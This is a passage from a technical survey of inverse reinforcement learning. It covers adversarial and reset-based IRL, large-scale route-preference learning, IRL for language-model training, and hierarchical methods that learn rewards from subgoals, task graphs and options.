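The learner's action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ are already known, so only $f$ has to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is again one half, but now $f(s,a)$ equals $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the log-probability of the expert's action. If $f$ is used as the reward, the expert's policy is optimal, but the reward may only encourage copying the expert's actions.

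The difficulty is that reward shaping makes the reward ambiguous. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Along a trajectory, the $\Phi$ terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can affect. The learner therefore can't tell the original reward from the shaped one using demonstrations. If it attaches the extra term to actions and someone then moves a wall, the same action leads to a different next state. The terms no longer cancel, and the wrong behaviour can earn more reward.

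Fu and colleagues therefore wrote $f$ as $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, so that $h$ can absorb the shaping. They proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and the states are suitably connected. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. On a four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training, the same method scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing the policy GAIL had learned before the change.

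This success came from restricting the reward to states, but the restriction can also hurt performance. On a running task where the environment did not change, the state-only version scored 892, while the version whose reward could depend on actions scored 1,840.

### Starting where the expert has been

Adversarial methods still have to explore. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, standard IRL needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions even to reduce the gap between the learner's score and the expert's to half the maximum possible score, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of steps. For example, if there are ten rooms in a row with four doors each, and only one sequence of doors leads to the reward, a learner that starts at the entrance may have to try most of the roughly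 one million sequences.

The demonstrations show which rooms lie on the right path. Swamy and colleagues use this by resetting the learner to states the expert visited. One of their algorithms works backwards. It places the learner in states from the expert's last step and learns which action to take there, then moves to the step before and learns that action with the later ones already fixed. Each stage is a one-step choice, which requires at most on the order of

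$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

interactions for an error of $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner considers and $\mathcal F$ the set of rewards. Doubling $T$ multiplies $T^3$ by eight, but it squares $|A|^T$.

The result assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and $\mathcal F$ contains the true reward. Even $\log|\Pi|$ can be large. If $\Pi$ contains every deterministic rule from states to actions, $\log|\Pi|$ is $|S|\log|A|$, so the bound again depends on the number of states. If it contains every rule from histories to actions, the bound is again exponential in $T$. There is a saving only when a fairly small set of policies includes the expert's.

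The learner must also be able to start from any chosen state, which many simulators allow. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this requirement impractical for robots that are hard to put into a particular position. It describes an alternative that adds the expert's recordings, labelled with high rewards, to the learner's own experience.

Resets can also reduce accuracy, because an early mistake can carry the learner into states where it never trained. Its shortfall can then grow with $T^2$, compared with $T$ for standard IRL. Swamy and colleagues' practical version mixes expert resets with ordinary starts. It found good policies significantly faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks.

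### Two hundred million road segments

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest published real-world application of IRL as of 2023, which inferred travellers' preferences from the routes they took. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn, with about 200 million states in total. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for individual road segments. Training used 110 million routes and took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over many machines.

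To make this possible, the team divided the world into regions with separate rewards and merged road segments that offered no choice of route. They also simplified planning by modelling a traveller as choosing noisily for a fixed number of steps and then taking the best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. With ten noisy steps, training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly better.

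A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. For driving worldwide, correct predictions rose from about 43 to 50 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent over a baseline that used travel times with hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team tested in a smaller set of cities, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent.

For driving in nine test cities, the hand-tuned baseline predicted 42.7 per cent of routes correctly. The new algorithm reached 45.5 per cent with a linear reward, 46.3 per cent with a neural network, and 50.3 per cent when each piece of road also had its own adjustment. With that same reward, maximum-entropy IRL reached 50.1 per cent. The adjustments for each piece of road therefore mattered much more than the choice between these two algorithms, but estimating them required a huge number of recorded trips.

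Some of these parameters have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which compensated for the error. The reward improves the predicted routes, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer that segment.

### Unstructured IRL in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to avoid alternating between reward and policy updates, which is slow and can make training unstable. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an expert-like action through a series of small corrections. The corrections point towards more probable actions. If the expert is noisy in the way maximum-entropy IRL assumes, those actions also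 have higher $Q^*$, so the corrections show how $Q^*$ varies between actions in the same state.

The corrections don't determine how good one state is compared with another, because adding any $b(s)$ to the value of every action in state $s$ leaves them unchanged. The algorithm chooses $b$ by keeping the implied rewards small and setting the value to zero where a task ends, then calculates the reward from the values. Changing $b$ adds $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$ to the reward, which is reward shaping again, so keeping the rewards small resolves part of the ambiguity in the demonstrations.

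In six simulated settings, training took between 0.4 and 1.9 hours, usually two to three times faster than the fastest competing method. The learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.66 for AIRL. The lowest correlation, 0.67, was in a kitchen task with four subtasks, where AIRL's was 0.44. Six of the nine methods compared had their lowest correlation on this task, but one task isn't enough to tell whether the subtasks were the cause. Results also worsened when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

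Language models are the other active area. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and the transitions are known exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes demonstrations as an alternative to the usual human comparisons between answers, which are costly and noisy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents the same two-player scheme as GAIL, with a reward trained to separate expert text from the model's own and a policy trained to reduce the difference. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that ordinary fine-tuning on expert text is equivalent to a form of IRL under standard assumptions, and extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model.

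Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted AIRL to written reasoning in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A discriminator trained only to separate expert text from model text can learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. To discourage this, they also counted the model's solutions as good when the final answer matched the expert's, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples.

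The best version of the method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and three sets of questions. On school mathematics problems, one model rose from 70.1 to 85.8 per cent correct with a single score at the end of each solution, but fell to 38.4 per cent with a separate score for every token. More detailed rewards were thus harder to optimise, although they give more information about where an argument goes wrong. Comparing final answers also gives the method a strong hint, so some of the gain may not come from what it inferred about reasoning.

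*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) instead trains a critic that reasons in words before judging which of two answers is the expert's. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) moves back towards hand-made features. It limits the discriminator to a small set of named properties of a response so that people can inspect the reward.

### Short memory and plentiful data

In the control tasks, the body's current position and speed are mostly enough to determine a good next move. In the road network, the reward for a route is the sum of the rewards for its segments. Each application also had a large supply of recorded trips, simulated practice or text. Even the road graph is small compared with state spaces built by combining facts, since just 28 yes-or-no variables define more than 200 million states.

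GAIL fails on the hallway patrol for the same reason as the standard methods if the state is only the current cell. Between A and B, the expert goes each way equally often, so the learner can match these frequencies by choosing a direction at random. The discriminator then cannot distinguish the learner from the expert, even though the learner visits the rooms in the wrong order.

Language models avoid this failure because their state includes all the earlier text, and their training on vast amounts of other text helps them pick out the parts that matter. A patrol learner could also take its whole history as input. But even if it learned what to remember, that knowledge would be spread across the network's weights, where it is hard to find or check. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) similarly describe traditional IRL's rewards as black boxes that are difficult to interpret and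 debug.

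## How does splitting a task into subtasks make its reward easier to learn?

A subtask is a part of a task that has its own end condition and reward. For example, a taxi driver's job splits into picking up a passenger and driving them to their destination. Hierarchical IRL divides one long planning problem that has a complicated reward into several short problems that have simple rewards.

Splitting a task into subtasks creates shorter problems, which need much less search. In the earlier example of ten rooms with four doors each, an extra reward after the fifth room reduces the search from about a million sequences of doors to 2,048, or 1,024 for each half. Facts that matter only elsewhere in the task can also be left out of a subtask. For example, a driver on the way to a passenger doesn't yet need to know the destination. And when two subtasks share a part, such as driving from one place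 to another, demonstrations of one provide data for the other. These benefits require the task to be divided suitably. An algorithm can look for a suitable division in the demonstrations, or a person can supply one.

### Explaining each action by a subgoal

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the recorded state-action pairs into groups and explain each group by a subgoal. They assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with respect to the current subgoal. In the simplest version, a subgoal is a single state $g$, and its reward function is a positive constant at $g$ and zero elsewhere. On a grid of 100 cells, each group therefore has only 100 candidate reward functions.

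The number of groups is unknown in advance, so the method needs a prior that allows any number. Michini and How use the Chinese restaurant process, which treats the pairs as customers choosing tables. If $n_j$ of the first $i-1$ pairs belong to group $j$, the next pair joins group $j$ or starts a new one with probabilities

$$P(\text{group } j)=\frac{n_j}{i-1+\eta},\qquad P(\text{new group})=\frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta}.$$

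Suppose $\eta=1$ and nine pairs already have a group, six with subgoal A and three with subgoal B. The tenth pair then joins A with probability 0.6, joins B with probability 0.3, and starts a new group with probability 0.1. A larger $\eta$ produces more subgoals. The algorithm combines this prior with the evidence from the actions:

1. Solve the MDP once for each distinct state in the demonstrations, treating that state as the goal, and store the values.
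2. Draw a new subgoal for each group, favouring states that explain the group's actions well.
3. Reassign each pair to a group, weighing the prior against how well each subgoal explains the action.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times.

All the planning happens in the first step, so if the demonstrations visit 60 different states, the method solves 60 planning problems, however many rounds of sampling follow. Each problem still covers the whole MDP, however, and Arora and Doshi note that large state spaces and long trajectories keep the computation heavy. Michini and colleagues later used approximate planning and existing robot controllers to avoid discretizing continuous states and actions.

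The saving in computation depends on the subgoal rewards being so simple, because richer local rewards bring back the inner loop of IRL. Nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation, a 2015 method by Ranchod and colleagues, allows each skill a richer reward. According to *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020), the method groups stretches of the demonstrations by skill, runs maximum-entropy IRL on each skill, and uses value iteration to compute the probability of the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, by Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), points out that this is computationally demanding because every sampling round involves several rounds of IRL.

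Michini and How's model also ignores the order of the demonstrations. This lets it handle tasks that begin and end in the same place, where methods that fit a single reward can fail. In the hallway patrol, it could explain the opposite moves between A and B by assigning them to different subgoals. But it would not learn when to pursue each subgoal, so an agent between A and B would still have no basis for choosing a direction.

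Šošić and colleagues also criticise the method for identifying subgoals without learning how they relate, and for giving no policy for new situations. In their model, the choice of subgoal depends on where or when an action occurs. Their model predicted behaviour significantly better than Michini and How's on every task they tried, even when the true reward was spread over many states and there were no real subgoals. A further extension, *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints Using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds constraints that apply only during part of a demonstration, such as keeping an object aligned with an axis.

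### Finding subtasks from changes in motion

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, look for subtasks in the way the demonstrator moves. In many physical tasks, important events such as touching an object coincide with a change in motion. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit several simple linear models of motion to short windows of the demonstrations, and mark each moment when the best-fitting model changes.
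2. Group marked points that lie close together in state and time across demonstrations. Each group defines a region that the agent must reach, and their timing gives the order.
3. Add a memory of the regions reached so far to the state.
4. Run maximum-entropy IRL on the enlarged states, so that the reward can differ from one stage to the next.

The memory is necessary because a reward for reaching the third region should count only after the agent has reached the second. HIRL stores one yes-or-no flag per region instead of the whole history. Four regions give 16 combinations of flags, but only five can occur because regions count only in order. The flags are enough for a single round of the hallway patrol, but they never reset, so after the first round the agent would again have no record of which room comes next.

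Krishnan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to park between two obstacles, with noise in the steering. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two intermediate goals, corresponding to positioning the car and turning it the right way before reversing. The car then trained on the learned reward by reinforcement learning. After 1,250 attempts it parked successfully 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a baseline without subtasks and 17 per cent for a policy copied directly from the demonstrations. With enough training, the reward from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL led to nearly the same peak performance (0.95 against 0.97, out of 1), so the subtasks mainly made learning faster.

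The difference was much larger when the car couldn't observe its own speed. At the same position, it sometimes needed to pull forward and sometimes to reverse, and its observations didn't indicate which. HIRL's flags supplied that information. After 2,000 attempts, the car succeeded 86 per cent of the time with HIRL and less than 10 per cent of the time with the alternatives. In this version of the task, the memory provided by the flags mattered more than the shorter planning problems.

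Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, developed the idea into a successor that learns a separate local reward for each segment. If $\mu_i$ is the centre of the next region, the reward in segment $i$ is

$$R_i(s)=-(s-\mu_i)^{\top}C_i\,(s-\mu_i).$$

The reward increases as the agent approaches $\mu_i$, and the matrix $C_i$ determines which kinds of deviation reduce it most. One version calculates $C_i$ directly from the variation in the demonstrations. If all the demonstrators stayed close to a marked line during a segment, straying from the line reduces the reward sharply, while deviation in a quantity that varied freely reduces it only slightly. This version needs neither a model of the environment nor a record of the demonstrator's actions, so it could in principle learn from video.

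The longer journal version of *SWIRL* describes tests on a surgical robot. In one task, the robot had to reach for a sheet of gauze, grasp it, lift it and pull it flat. From 15 demonstrations of about 48 actions each, the algorithm found four segments that matched these stages. The score measured how uneven the gauze remained over the course of the task, and zero was ideal. A single policy copied from the demonstrations scored −7,591 and never grasped the gauze. Copying each segment separately scored −3,516, and adding the learned rewards and 100 practice runs improved this to −3,110. About nine tenths of the total gain came from dividing the task, before any reward learning. Without the copied policies as a starting point, the robot completed only the first two stages.

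In a second task, the robot learned from five demonstrations to move to the start of a straight line on gauze and follow it. It then succeeded in 11 of 15 trials of cutting along a mixture of straight and curved lines. Two of the four failures came from imprecise movement, and the other two from the gauze changing shape.

### Supplying the subtasks by hand

A learner can start with a division into subtasks that someone has written down, instead of discovering the subtasks itself. *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Hsu and Lee, 2022) takes its division from MAXQ, a framework for hierarchical reinforcement learning that Thomas Dietterich published in 2000. MAXQ arranges subtasks in a task graph. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a list of permitted actions, and its own reward for how it ends. An action can be a basic move or another subtask.

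The standard example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. The passenger waits at one of four terminals or sits in the taxi, and the destination is one of the same four terminals. The full problem has $25\times5\times4=500$ states. Its task graph has one subtask for picking up the passenger and one for dropping them off, and both call a third for driving to a given terminal. Picking up the passenger doesn't depend on the destination, which leaves $25\times5=125$ states. Dropping them off depends only on the taxi's position and the destination, which leaves $25\times4=100$ states. Driving to a given terminal depends only on the taxi's position, which leaves 25.

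Gao and colleagues' method, CHIRL, attaches a small neural network, or module, to each node of such a graph. A node can stand for a subtask or for another circumstance that affects the reward, such as whether traffic drives on the left. A path through the graph from the root to a leaf specifies a complete context, and the reward in that context passes the features $\phi$ of the current state through each module $m$ on the path in turn:

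$$R(\phi)=m_N(\cdots m_1(m_0(\phi))\cdots).$$

Training uses the maximum-entropy gradient. Each update adjusts only the modules on the current path. Other paths share some of these modules, so data from one context improves the reward in others. CHIRL still solves a planning problem in every round, but the subtasks make it smaller. Someone must draw the graph and label every step of the demonstrations with its context.

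Gao and colleagues illustrate the saving with four context variables, A, B, C and D, which have 20, 30, 10 and 20 possible values. A separate reward for every combination would need $20\times30\times10\times20=120{,}000$ sets of parameters. With shared modules, they give a total of 1,250. The formula they print is

$$|A|+|C|+(|A|+|B|+|C|)\,|D|,$$

which actually comes to 1,230. Replacing the first $|C|$ with $|B|$ gives 1,250, so the formula probably contains a misprint. Either way, the number of parameter sets falls roughly a hundredfold, because most of the numbers of values add up instead of multiplying.

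Gao and colleagues compared CHIRL with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, with DeepIRL, which represents the whole reward as a single neural network, and with a version of HIRL that learns a nearly independent reward for each context. All the methods received the same context labels. On the three smaller tasks, the measure was how much true reward the learned behaviour lost compared with the best possible behaviour, and the results appear only as curves:

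- **Grid.** A robot on a 5 by 5 grid had to reach one of four destinations. CHIRL and HIRL did about equally well, and both clearly beat the other two methods. With only one context variable, there was little for the graph to share.
- **Junction.** A vehicle on a 32 by 32 grid had to cross an intersection, with left-hand or right-hand traffic and an instruction to go straight, turn left or turn right. CHIRL did best and began to pull ahead of HIRL. DeepIRL learned to keep to the correct side but confused going straight with turning.
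- **Taxi.** CHIRL learned a good reward from 64 or more demonstrations and trained faster than DeepIRL and HIRL. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the grid to 20 by 20, its lead over HIRL in training time grew.

In another taxi test, a version of CHIRL that kept all 500 states for every subtask still learned a good reward but took longer. Leaving out irrelevant variables therefore saved computation in this task but wasn't necessary for accuracy.

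The largest test used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a view from above as the input to the reward. There is no known true reward for this task, so Gao and colleagues measured how far the predicted paths lay from the demonstrated ones:

| Method | Full routes | Intersections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepIRL | 0.713 m | 2.248 m |
| HIRL with context labels | 0.542 m | 0.434 m |
| CHIRL | 0.440 m | 0.234 m |

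Giving each context its own reward removed most of the error at intersections, where the context matters most. Sharing modules through the graph then nearly halved the remaining error.

### Asking a person for subgoals

Many people without the expertise to draw a complete task graph could still point to a doorway that a robot has to pass through. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of help to avoid unnecessary demonstrations. A person first demonstrates the whole task once or twice and marks the states that practically every successful route must include. The agent learns an initial reward and tries to reach the marked states in order. It fails a subtask if reaching the next marked state takes more than the minimum number of steps plus a fixed allowance. The person then demonstrates only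 the failed subtask, and the agent updates its reward, using its failures as examples of what to avoid.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on grids of up to 32 by 32 cells and on a parking task with about 5,000 states. The agent reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrated steps than either ordinary maximum-entropy IRL or a version in which each failure led to another demonstration of the whole task. Pan and colleagues say it needed "only a fraction" of the usual data, but they don't give a percentage. On the largest grid, the version with whole-task demonstrations did slightly better at the start of training.

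People chose the subgoals in these experiments, but a shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations. Real demonstrations would contain mistakes, and the count of demonstrated steps excludes the time a person spends marking subgoals and watching for failures. The extra demonstrations also affect the learned reward, because maximum-entropy IRL tends to give higher rewards to states that appear more often in the data. Pan and colleagues deliberately use this to raise the reward of the marked states, so the learned reward for a doorway partly reflects how often the teacher had to demonstrate it.

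### Ready-made skills

A designer can also provide the behaviour for each subtask and leave the learner to work out when to use it. This kind of multi-step skill is called an option, and it consists of a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping rule. Hwang, Lee and Hwang proposed rewards compatible with options in 2019, and Venuto and colleagues followed with an adversarial method in 2020. According to Gao and colleagues, both methods use options to speed up reward learning but have only one level of hierarchy, whereas subtasks in the taxi graph call other subtasks.

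In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) applied options to a game of capture the flag between two teams of two boats. They wrote seven options by hand, including attacking, guarding the flag and retreating. People played 50 simulated games by choosing options with a keyboard, and won 47. A policy that copied these choices won 99 of 100 games against the computer opponent. A policy that copied the boats' basic steering commands in the same 50 games won 2 of 100. The difference shows how much easier a strategy is to learn at the level of options, though the options already contained much of the skill.

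To learn a reward, SPLASH adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copied policy and assumes that noisier games are worse. It discards pairs of games whose final scores contradict this ranking. The reward function $R$ then has to make the better game $\tau_j$ probable as the winner of a comparison with the worse game $\tau_i$:

$$P(\tau_j\text{ better than }\tau_i)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}R(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}R(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}R(s)}.$$

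Further terms raise the reward at the end of a won game above its starting level and lower it at the end of a lost one. This reward followed the true score much more closely than the reward from D-REX, an earlier method that also ranks games by noise, and it fell when the opponents scored. But Crowley and colleagues didn't train a policy on it. Real boats used the copied policy in three games on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, drawing one and losing one. The reward is also a function of the state without a hierarchy, so the experiment supports hierarchical demonstrations more than hierarchical rewards.

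Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, derive a hierarchical reward from written instructions instead of demonstrations. A language model writes two reward functions as code. The low-level reward $r_L(s,o,a)$ depends on the state $s$, the current option $o$ and the action $a$, so it can regulate how the agent carries out a subtask. The high-level reward $r_H(o^-,s,o)$ also depends on the previous option $o^-$, so it can regulate the order of subtasks. Qian and colleagues prove that this form can express preferences that a reward $r(s,a)$ can't. In the hallway patrol, for example, with one option for going to each room, the high-level reward can be higher for going to B after A and to C after B. The previous option alone wouldn't be enough if the next room depended on the last two.

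In a simulated rescue task, the agent was told to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. Among the generated rewards that still let the agent complete the task, 77 per cent of the hierarchical ones led it to follow this instruction perfectly, against 12.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. In a cooking task, both forms could express the required order of chopping, but the figures were 93 and 10 per cent, so the hierarchical form also made a correct reward easier for the language model to write. Human raters gave the cook 4.5 out of 5 for following the instructions with hierarchical rewards and 1.7 with ordinary ones. Designers supplied the options in both tasks, and finding suitable options automatically is still an open problem.

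### When the division is wrong

Extra subtasks can slow learning down. Krishnan and colleagues built a maze of 11 by 10 cells with only one route to the goal. Ordinary IRL already rewarded the agent for following that route, so cutting it into segments added nothing useful and made learning take 60 per cent longer. Badly placed subgoals can make learning fail. When Pan and colleagues chose subgoals at random, the method worked on a 12 by 12 grid, where some subgoals probably fell near the important states, but failed on a 16 by 16 grid.

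Changes in motion are only an indirect sign of a subgoal. If every demonstrator swerves around the same pothole, HIRL may treat the swerve as a region the agent must visit, even after the road is repaired. HIRL may also miss a room that a patrol has to visit if the patrol walks straight through it. Both HIRL and SWIRL assume that all demonstrators complete the subtasks in the same order, so they don't fit demonstrations in which some people wash the dishes before wiping the table and others do the opposite.

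HIRL divides the demonstrations before it learns the rewards, so it can't easily recover from a bad division. Šošić and colleagues criticise it for passing only a single best estimate from each stage to the next, so that later evidence can't correct an earlier mistake. Methods that infer the segments and rewards together can revise both, but may have to run IRL many times. One argument for keeping the stages separate is that they can use different features, since the best data for dividing a task, such as camera images, may be unsuitable for defining a reward.

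A division that suits the demonstrations may also stop working in a new environment. In one SWIRL test, turning right began to make the car accelerate too. The success rate of the policy copied from the demonstrations fell from 95 per cent to zero, while SWIRL kept working fairly well because its regions were still the right places to reach. But a new obstacle on top of one of those regions could make the task impossible, since the agent must reach every region before it can finish. The agent can keep track of which regions it has reached, so this kind of failure can be detected.

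An incorrect task graph may be harder to notice. Gao and colleagues tested only graphs that suited their tasks. In the taxi graph, the driving subtask depends only on the taxi's position and the target terminal, not on whether a passenger is on board. If the demonstrator takes smoother roads with a passenger, the subtask has no variable to represent this preference. CHIRL would then fit one compromise reward to both kinds of driving, and more demonstrations would reduce the uncertainty in that reward without separating the two.

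## What changes when the demonstrator plans in a hierarchy?

A person can plan in a hierarchy even when their reward has no hierarchy. Suppose Anna and Ben both drive to the shops by way of a petrol station. Anna needs petrol, so filling up is a subtask with its own reward. Ben has a full tank, but he knows the way to the petrol station and can find the shops from there. Their recorded routes may be identical. A method that looks for subtasks in the reward would give the petrol station a positive reward in both cases, which is correct only for Anna.

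### Why people plan this way

Choosing the best action at every moment would take an impossible amount of computation. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion motor control choices in a lifetime. He imagines a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest in the world, listing every possible sequence of English words. After a year, it would have reached sequences of only eleven words.

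In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says that people cope by working inside a "deeply nested hierarchy" of routines. Someone typing a sentence thinks about how to finish it and doesn't consider the countless other things they could do next, even though some might be better. In his example, a writer commits to an essay, chooses among subtasks such as writing the introduction, and only later decides on words and keystrokes. He concludes that a machine probably needs to know a good deal about these hierarchies to understand human actions.

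An algorithm that ignores the limits on people's planning can be badly wrong about what they want. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. An algorithm that assumed he planned perfectly would have to conclude that he wanted to lose.

### Options and the familiar detour

Researchers usually model such routines as options, each consisting of a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping rule. "Drive to work" might start anywhere in town, follow the familiar roads and stop at the office. An ordinary action counts as an option that ends after one step, so a person who plans with options can still choose one action at a time.

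Options make plans shorter, but they can also make them worse. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that single actions can always express an optimal policy, whereas a fixed set of options may exclude it. For example, a robot limited to a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail at a stuck door that needs an unusual push.

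Cundy and Filan (2018) apply this idea to IRL in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a taxi driver who works one cell east of a landmark called B. The driver finds it easier to reach B by going to work first and then moving one cell west.

The cost of misreading this habit is easy to calculate. Say each move costs 1, and the familiar route takes the driver through the cell directly above B. Going straight to B from there takes one move, and going by way of the workplace takes three. If a Boltzmann-rational driver with $\beta=0.8$ chooses between only these two routes, the probability of the detour is

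$$\frac{e^{-0.8\times3}}{e^{-0.8\times1}+e^{-0.8\times3}}\approx0.17.$$

Suppose instead that the driver enjoys the two extra cells, so entering them carries no penalty. Both routes then have a total penalty of 1, and the probability of the detour rises to 0.5. After five detours, the evidence favours this incorrect reward by about 230 to 1, and each further detour roughly triples the odds.

The detour can be sensible for a driver who makes mistakes. Suppose B is eight moves away, and a driver who decides one move at a time goes the right way 80 per cent of the time and the opposite way otherwise. The driver then advances 0.6 of a cell per move on average, so the trip takes about 13 moves. If the driver can follow a nine-move route to work without error, going to work first and then finding B takes about 11 moves. The detour therefore saves moves even if the driver places no value on being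 at work.

### Adding up the hidden choices

Cundy and Filan's Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning (BIHRL) assumes that the demonstrator makes Boltzmann-rational choices among options. The probability $P(o\mid s,\theta)$ of starting option $o$ in state $s$ under a candidate reward $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q(s,o;\theta))$.

Here $Q(s,o;\theta)$ is the demonstrator's expected total reward from starting the option and then continuing to choose in the same noisy way. Standard Bayesian IRL often uses the value of acting optimally afterwards instead. Counting later mistakes gives a reliable routine an advantage over a long series of separate decisions.

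A recording contains moves, however, and not the options behind them. Three moves east to the office could be three separate decisions, one use of "drive to work", or a single move followed by that option. BIHRL therefore adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences $z=(o_1,o_2,\ldots)$ that could have produced the demonstration $\tau$:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\sum_z P(\tau\mid z)\prod_k P(o_k\mid s_k,\theta).$$

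In this formula, $s_k$ is the state in which option $o_k$ starts, and $P(\tau\mid z)$ is the probability that carrying out the options in $z$ produces exactly the recorded moves. The rest of the method follows Bayesian IRL, so it keeps the inner loop, which now evaluates options as additional choices.

### Taxi drivers and Wikipedia players

Cundy and Filan tested BIHRL on the 500-state taxi problem. The driver loses 1 point per move and 10 for a failed pick-up or drop-off, and gains 20 for delivering the passenger. The learner knew all of this, but not which cells, up to five, the driver could enter without losing a point. The paper gives about 6.7 million possible rewards, but that figure counts each ordering of the same cells separately. There are only 68,406 distinct sets.

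The demonstrations came from a simulated driver whose options led to cells near the landmarks. Given these options, BIHRL kept assigning a high probability to the true reward as the number of trips rose to five. Ordinary Bayesian IRL assigned the true reward a lower probability as trips were added, because each trip repeated the same misleading habits.

In a harder version, BIHRL assumed only that the driver had up to three options, each leading by a shortest route to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five trips, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while ordinary Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03. The test favoured BIHRL, since the simulated driver planned exactly as the method assumes and the comparison used the correct value of $\beta$.

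Cundy and Filan also used records of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking as few links as possible. They gave the model a penalty of 1 for each click, a reward of 20 for the target page, and options for navigating to the pages players visited most, such as "United States" and "Europe". The only unknown was the target. From the first few clicks, the model had to distinguish the player's true target from a random page the same number of links away, so guessing would be right half the time.

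Adding options raised the average accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent. The model fitted the training games best when it had about 150 options and treated players' choices as much more reliable within an option than between options. Cundy and Filan find that number plausible, since a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well. But the list of popular pages also gave the hierarchical model information about where players tend to go, which the ordinary model lacked. Some of the gain could come from that information, whether or not players plan in a hierarchy. An earlier method that used hand-made features of the articles' text did better than both models.

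### What the extra realism costs

The number of option sequences that could have produced a recording can grow exponentially with its length. In the worst case, every stretch of two or more moves matches some option, so an option may or may not end at each point between two moves. A recording of 20 moves can then be divided in $2^{19}$ (524,288) ways. BIHRL lists every sequence that fits the recording. Cundy and Filan removed Wikispeedia games of more than 20 steps because of the computation they required, though these games made up less than 0.3 per cent of the data.

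If the options are known, a program can add up the probabilities of the possible option sequences without listing each one. The next choice of option depends only on the current state, so the program can store the total probability of the sequences that end at each point in the recording and use earlier totals to calculate later ones. A 20-move recording contains only 210 stretches of consecutive moves to check against each option, and the computation for this step grows polynomially with the length of the recording.

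Unknown options are a more serious obstacle. An option could follow any of $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. Cundy and Filan write this as $|S|^{|A|}$, which is far smaller. With six actions and 500 states, the correct formula gives about $10^{389}$ policies and theirs gives about $10^{16}$. The learner must also work out which set of options the person has, and there are $2^{|A|^{|S|}}$ possible sets. The taxi experiment was manageable because its assumptions left only 697 sets. Cundy and Filan say their method won't scale to inferring the 150 options in the Wikispeedia model.

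Recording the options directly avoids this search. Crowley and colleagues could record them because their players selected each manoeuvre with a keyboard. People going about their daily lives leave no such record, so someone has to supply a short list of likely options or a strong prior over them.

### Detours as evidence of subgoals

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) explains detours in the opposite way, by placing the hierarchy in the task. An agent must reach a sequence of subgoals in order before it receives a reward at its destination, and it plans approximately rationally to reach each one. Michini and How use a Chinese restaurant prior to group individual actions, and this model uses the same prior to group whole paths that share a subgoal sequence.

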